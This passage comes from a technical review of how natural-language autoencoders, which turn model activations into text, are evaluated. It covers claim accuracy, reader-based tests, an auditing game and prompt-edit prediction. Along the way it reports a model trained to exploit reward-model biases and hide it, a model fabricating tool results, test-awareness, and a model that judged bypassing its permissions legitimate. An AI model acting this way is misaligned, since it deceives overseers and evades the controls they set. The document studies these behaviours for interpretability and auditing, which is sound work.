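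None of these rules penalizes vagueness, because claim checking has no counterpart to recall. At the Opus 4.6 NLA's rates of 64% for themes and 24% for specific details, an explanation with five claims of each kind would have 44% of its claims correct on average. Deleting the details would raise that to 64%, and replacing the whole text with a single obvious claim, "this is written in English", would raise it to 100% for any English source. Adding a claim improves the expected share only if the claim is more likely to be true than the existing claims are on average.

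### Training on true and false claims

Bazzani and Mossing used claim checking as a training signal for NLAs that read Qwen3-8B. When they first penalized false claims throughout training, false claims became less common, but apparently because the text grew vaguer and more hedged. One source text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the penalty mentioned only a "likely university setting", which is safer but much less informative.

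They therefore saved the new reward for a short final phase, 50 iterations after the usual 500. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the source, four sampled continuations of it and a group of explanations, and gives each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The total reward is

$$r=r_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

with $\beta=0.0213$, chosen so that the judge's score accounts for about half of the variation in reward.

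To discourage vagueness, the judge is instructed to reward specific, correct claims highly, penalize errors heavily, and give almost no credit for statements that are true but empty. This worked fairly well. Claims became substantially more accurate, and rated vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear loss was that the NLA less often mentioned concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activation.

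Instructions like these can't remove the incentive to be vague altogether. If a detail earns $g$ when it is right and costs $l$ when it is wrong, including it pays only if its chance of being right is above

$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct claim, the threshold for keeping a claim is 50%, so details that are right 24% of the time should be dropped and themes that are right 64% of the time should be kept. If the penalty is twice the reward, the threshold rises to 67%, and a verbalizer that can't tell which of its guesses are right should drop the themes too.

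Denamganaï recommends testing an explanation against equally specific rival explanations. A vague explanation then has to outperform an equally vague one, so being hard to contradict gives it no advantage.

### Asking a reader who sees only the explanation

Task scoring requires an explanation to contain something useful. Lek and colleagues use three kinds of question:

- **Properties of the source.** Twelve tasks ask about such things as topic, sentiment, tense or whether a certain name occurs, with 2 to 14 possible answers.
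- **The continuation.** The reader picks the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates.
- **The model's behaviour.** The reader predicts whether the model will answer a user, refuse, or ask for clarification.

An explanation that conveys only the topic can do well on many of these questions. Lek and colleagues therefore add a stricter test, with pairs of similar sources that give opposite answers to one question. In their example, the sources are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. The reader answers once with the right explanation and once with the explanation of the other source. The score, called hard-negative separation, is

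$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $p$ is the probability the reader gives it. The table compares this score with claim checking for the first source. It assumes that the reader puts 90% on whichever answer the explanation supports, and that the other source gets the same kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Claims supported | Separation (nats) |
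|---|---|---|
| Exact: Alice lent Bob a book | 100% | 2.2 |
| Vague: someone lent a book | 100% | 0 |
| Incomplete: the last word is "book" | 100% | 0 |
| Vacuous: English text | 100% | 0 |
| Embellished: Alice lent Bob a book, a novel, in a café, on a Tuesday | 25% | 2.2 |
| False: Bob lent Alice a book | 0% | −2.2 |

Claim checking doesn't distinguish between the first four explanations. The three invented details in the fifth don't lower its separation score, and adding more wouldn't lower it either.

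Separation has two parts, the gain from reading the right explanation instead of none and the penalty from reading the wrong one. Late in training, the gain was 0.31 to 0.49 nats and the penalty 0.91 to 1.86. This could suggest that explanations mislead readers more than they inform them, but the imbalance is mostly arithmetic. With no explanation the reader is at chance, so for a reader who puts probability $p$ on the answer that an explanation supports, the parts are

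$$\text{gain}=\log\frac{p}{0.5}\qquad\text{penalty}=\log\frac{0.5}{1-p}$$

The gain can never exceed $\log 2\approx 0.69$, while the penalty has no upper limit. At 90% confidence they are 0.59 and 1.61.

### Useful explanations made mostly of false claims

Lek and colleagues applied these tests to the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the reader and judge.

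| Model explained | Properties of the source | Continuation | Behaviour (F1) | Assertion risk | Tokens in failed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

More than three quarters of the assessed claims fail in every case, yet readers answer most questions correctly. A false detail can point to the right kind of text. For example, one source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives three different names, all wrong, but a reader can still tell that the passage is about someone's real name and that another name probably comes next.

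When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, separation rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates, so the explanations gained information specific to their sources. Assertion risk and writing defects also grew. The researchers report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction quality and an index of these two problems. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they seem, because almost any two quantities that rise during the same training run will correlate.

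Flow-NLA, which rewards an explanation for helping to remove noise from the activation, reduced the problems without much loss of usefulness. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training, then for Flow-NLA:

| Model explained | Properties of the source | Assertion risk | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% / 80.3% | 83.7% / 71.9% | 1.63 / 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% / 83.8% | 77.8% / 60.8% | 1.38 / 0.89 |
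| Apertus 8B | 77.5% / 78.4% | 81.3% / 72.8% | 1.50 / 0.75 |

The separation scores suggest that vaguer text, which lowered assertion risk for Bazzani and Mossing, explains at most a small part of the fall here. Flow-NLA matched ordinary training on Apertus, and its mismatch penalty was only 0.10 nats lower on Qwen and 0.16 lower on Gemma. The denoising reward may not be the only cause of the fall, because Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor, which the ordinary recipe doesn't do. Between 61% and 73% of the claims still fail, so the explanations can't be trusted without checking.

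### Answers the reader could have had anyway

A correct answer doesn't show that the activation was needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of NLA explanations. It is reasonable to use the tests to compare NLAs with each other, as they do, but a high score is not a reason to read the explanation instead of the input.

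*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two older methods with a plain model given only the input text and the question. The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. LIT, a verbalizer trained to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage, was right 64% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, and so was the same Llama model without activations. On Ministral 8B, LIT got 61% and the plain model got 68%. Patchscopes, which inserts one activation into a model not trained for the task, got 38% on Llama and 27% on Ministral.

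Outside knowledge can also enter through the verbalizer. Li and colleagues found that the verbalizer made up answers from its own knowledge when it had learned facts that the model under study had not. Such an answer may be true of the world but false as a description of the activation. The control that Lek and colleagues ran, asking the questions with no explanation, can't detect this problem because it only checks whether the reader already knows the answers.

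An explanation that copies the source can score as well on these tests as it does on reconstruction, because a verbatim quotation contains no false claims and answers every question about the source. Bazzani and Mossing tried an NLA that reads 12 consecutive activations, and its longest verbatim quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. It scored no worse on most of their other tests. To detect an explanation that merely repeats the source, evaluators would need a comparison with someone who has the source.

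### Questions the source doesn't easily answer

Bazzani and Mossing looked for questions that Qwen3-8B, the model under study, can't answer well from the text. They chose a blogger's age group, the period a passage of prose dates from, and the native language of someone writing in English, and removed documents that gave the answer away. They worded each question in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. The explanations therefore contain information that Qwen has but can't readily report.

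An auditor may gain much less from the NLA, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, and an auditor with access to Opus could often just ask it. The test shows that an NLA can extract latent knowledge. This ability matters most when no stronger model is available to read the same text.

Their second test checks whether the NLA's explanations reveal why the model made a mistake. Qwen sees 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. Sometimes it picks that wrong option only because of the square, and sometimes it would have picked it anyway. The researchers find out which by removing the square and asking again. A judge then reads the NLA's explanation at the square and estimates the chance that the square influenced Qwen's answer. This estimate is a claim about the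 model's processing that can be checked against the result without the square. However, the judge also gets 48 labelled explanations from other cases, so it could learn to recognize wording patterns that would mean nothing to an ordinary reader.

To test for fabrication, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations contained phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. The judge flagged only about 1% of the explanations of honest transcripts. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

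Every test Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 training iterations. After that, some kept improving, but two got worse even as reconstruction improved. One was for the historical period of a text, and the other was for whether an explanation mentions a plausible technique for a mathematics problem that Qwen had to answer immediately. The second test is lenient, because naming a standard technique for that kind of problem would pass and one success in five tries is enough. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that as training continues, details that help reconstruction more displace information an auditor would want, which fits how FVE works. Scores for the hint test and the blogger's age stayed roughly flat after the initial improvement, perhaps because the activations contain little more information about them.

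### An audit with and without an NLA

The auditing game in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is closer to real use, since the investigator can question the model and discard bad leads. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

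The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeds if its report establishes that the target model knows it is exploiting documented reward-model biases. Showing that the model favors chocolate isn't enough. In a typical success, the agent gets the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applies the NLA to the response, and finds text that connects the chocolate to those biases.

According to Anthropic, agents with no access to training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the early training text, because they usually found the fictional paper almost at once. SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these settings. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found.

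This is the best evidence that an NLA can be useful for something beyond describing its input, because the agents without one could question the same model. But the researchers had advantages that a real auditor might lack. They chose a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the concept that ties them together. They also built the NLA from the target model itself, so the verbalizer had the fictional paper in its own weights. It may have been recalling the paper in response to a hint in the activation, much as the verbalizers that Li and colleagues studied used their own knowledge. The source doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it does matter to anyone who uses the win rate to measure how faithfully the text describes an activation.

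### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on behaviour that nobody implanted. Its system, CHIVE, searches real conversations for surprising responses and edits the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. Changing only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", reduced this to 1 of 30.

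A predictor reads the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. True cases are edits that changed it by at least 50 points, and false ones are edits that changed it by at most 15. The false cases are hard because an investigating model had thought each of those edits worth trying. This is counterfactual simulation again, with a language model in the person's place. Some predictors can also use a tool to read the model's activations, up to five times per question. These are the AUCs on 1,294 edits for Gemma:

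| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens read made no real difference for Opus (−0.012 to +0.004 relative to the baseline).

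The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these clues to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001, so nearly all the useful information in them was already in the transcript.

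Predictors also seem to have treated a missing clue as evidence that an edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned, because the name was a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA's text listed famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

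The NLA for Gemma 3 27B was the one Anthropic released, and Lek and colleagues measured its assertion risk at 76.3%. A more truthful NLA might do better, although more accurate statements about the input would still leave out what caused the behaviour. The result also doesn't contradict the auditing game, where any mention of the fictional Oxford paper stood out because the paper was absent from the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is nearly always in the prompt, where the predictor can already see it.

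Supporters of NLAs often value them for suggesting hypotheses that investigators can test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked how surprising those hypotheses were in four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at its cause. In every case, the NLA's answer was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Someone who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a case study is weak evidence for an NLA if a model that never saw the activations could have proposed the same hypothesis.

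### Claims about the model's own processing

Claim checking can't verify the claims that make NLAs most interesting. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths about what the activation encodes, and truths about the whole computation, such as what a model plans or intends. A transcript is enough to check only claims about the input. Lek and colleagues therefore exclude claims about hidden computation from assertion risk. The judge that Bazzani and Mossing used in training neither rewards nor penalizes a claim about the model's inner state, but its instructions tell it to give the lowest score to a text that is mostly uncheckable. Training on that score could discourage the claims an auditor is looking for.

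*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) distinguishes whether a claim is true of the source from whether it is grounded in the activation. A tester measures grounding by reversing a single claim and recording how much worse the reconstruction gets. This requires no source text, so in principle it also works for claims about plans and beliefs. The edit has to be very small, because changing anything else can inflate the apparent grounding several times over. The measure also depends on a reconstructor that responds to single claims, and the one Denamganaï tested barely did.

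Researchers can also change something that should affect the model's state and see whether the explanations change with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can compare how often statements such as "this feels like a constructed scenario" appear in different conditions, even though nobody can check any single one. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became less common, or at least no more common, when researchers rewrote test prompts to look realistic.

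A reader of the transcripts might have noticed the same differences, since test prompts are often recognizable as tests. The steering experiment is more convincing because it changed the activations directly. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, adding a direction associated with being tested increased the suspicion that the NLA reported, and subtracting the direction reduced it. This supports the general trend, but it doesn't show that any one report is right or that a rate of 26% means the model was suspicious 26% of the time.

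Claims about a model's beliefs often imply a testable prediction. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a finding that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The finding is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it considered the bypass illegitimate. An investigator could test this by making the prohibition clearer and running the model again, although it is often hard to change one belief without changing anything else. Until someone has run such an experiment, Karvonen and colleagues would treat a causal claim from one of these tools as only suggestive.
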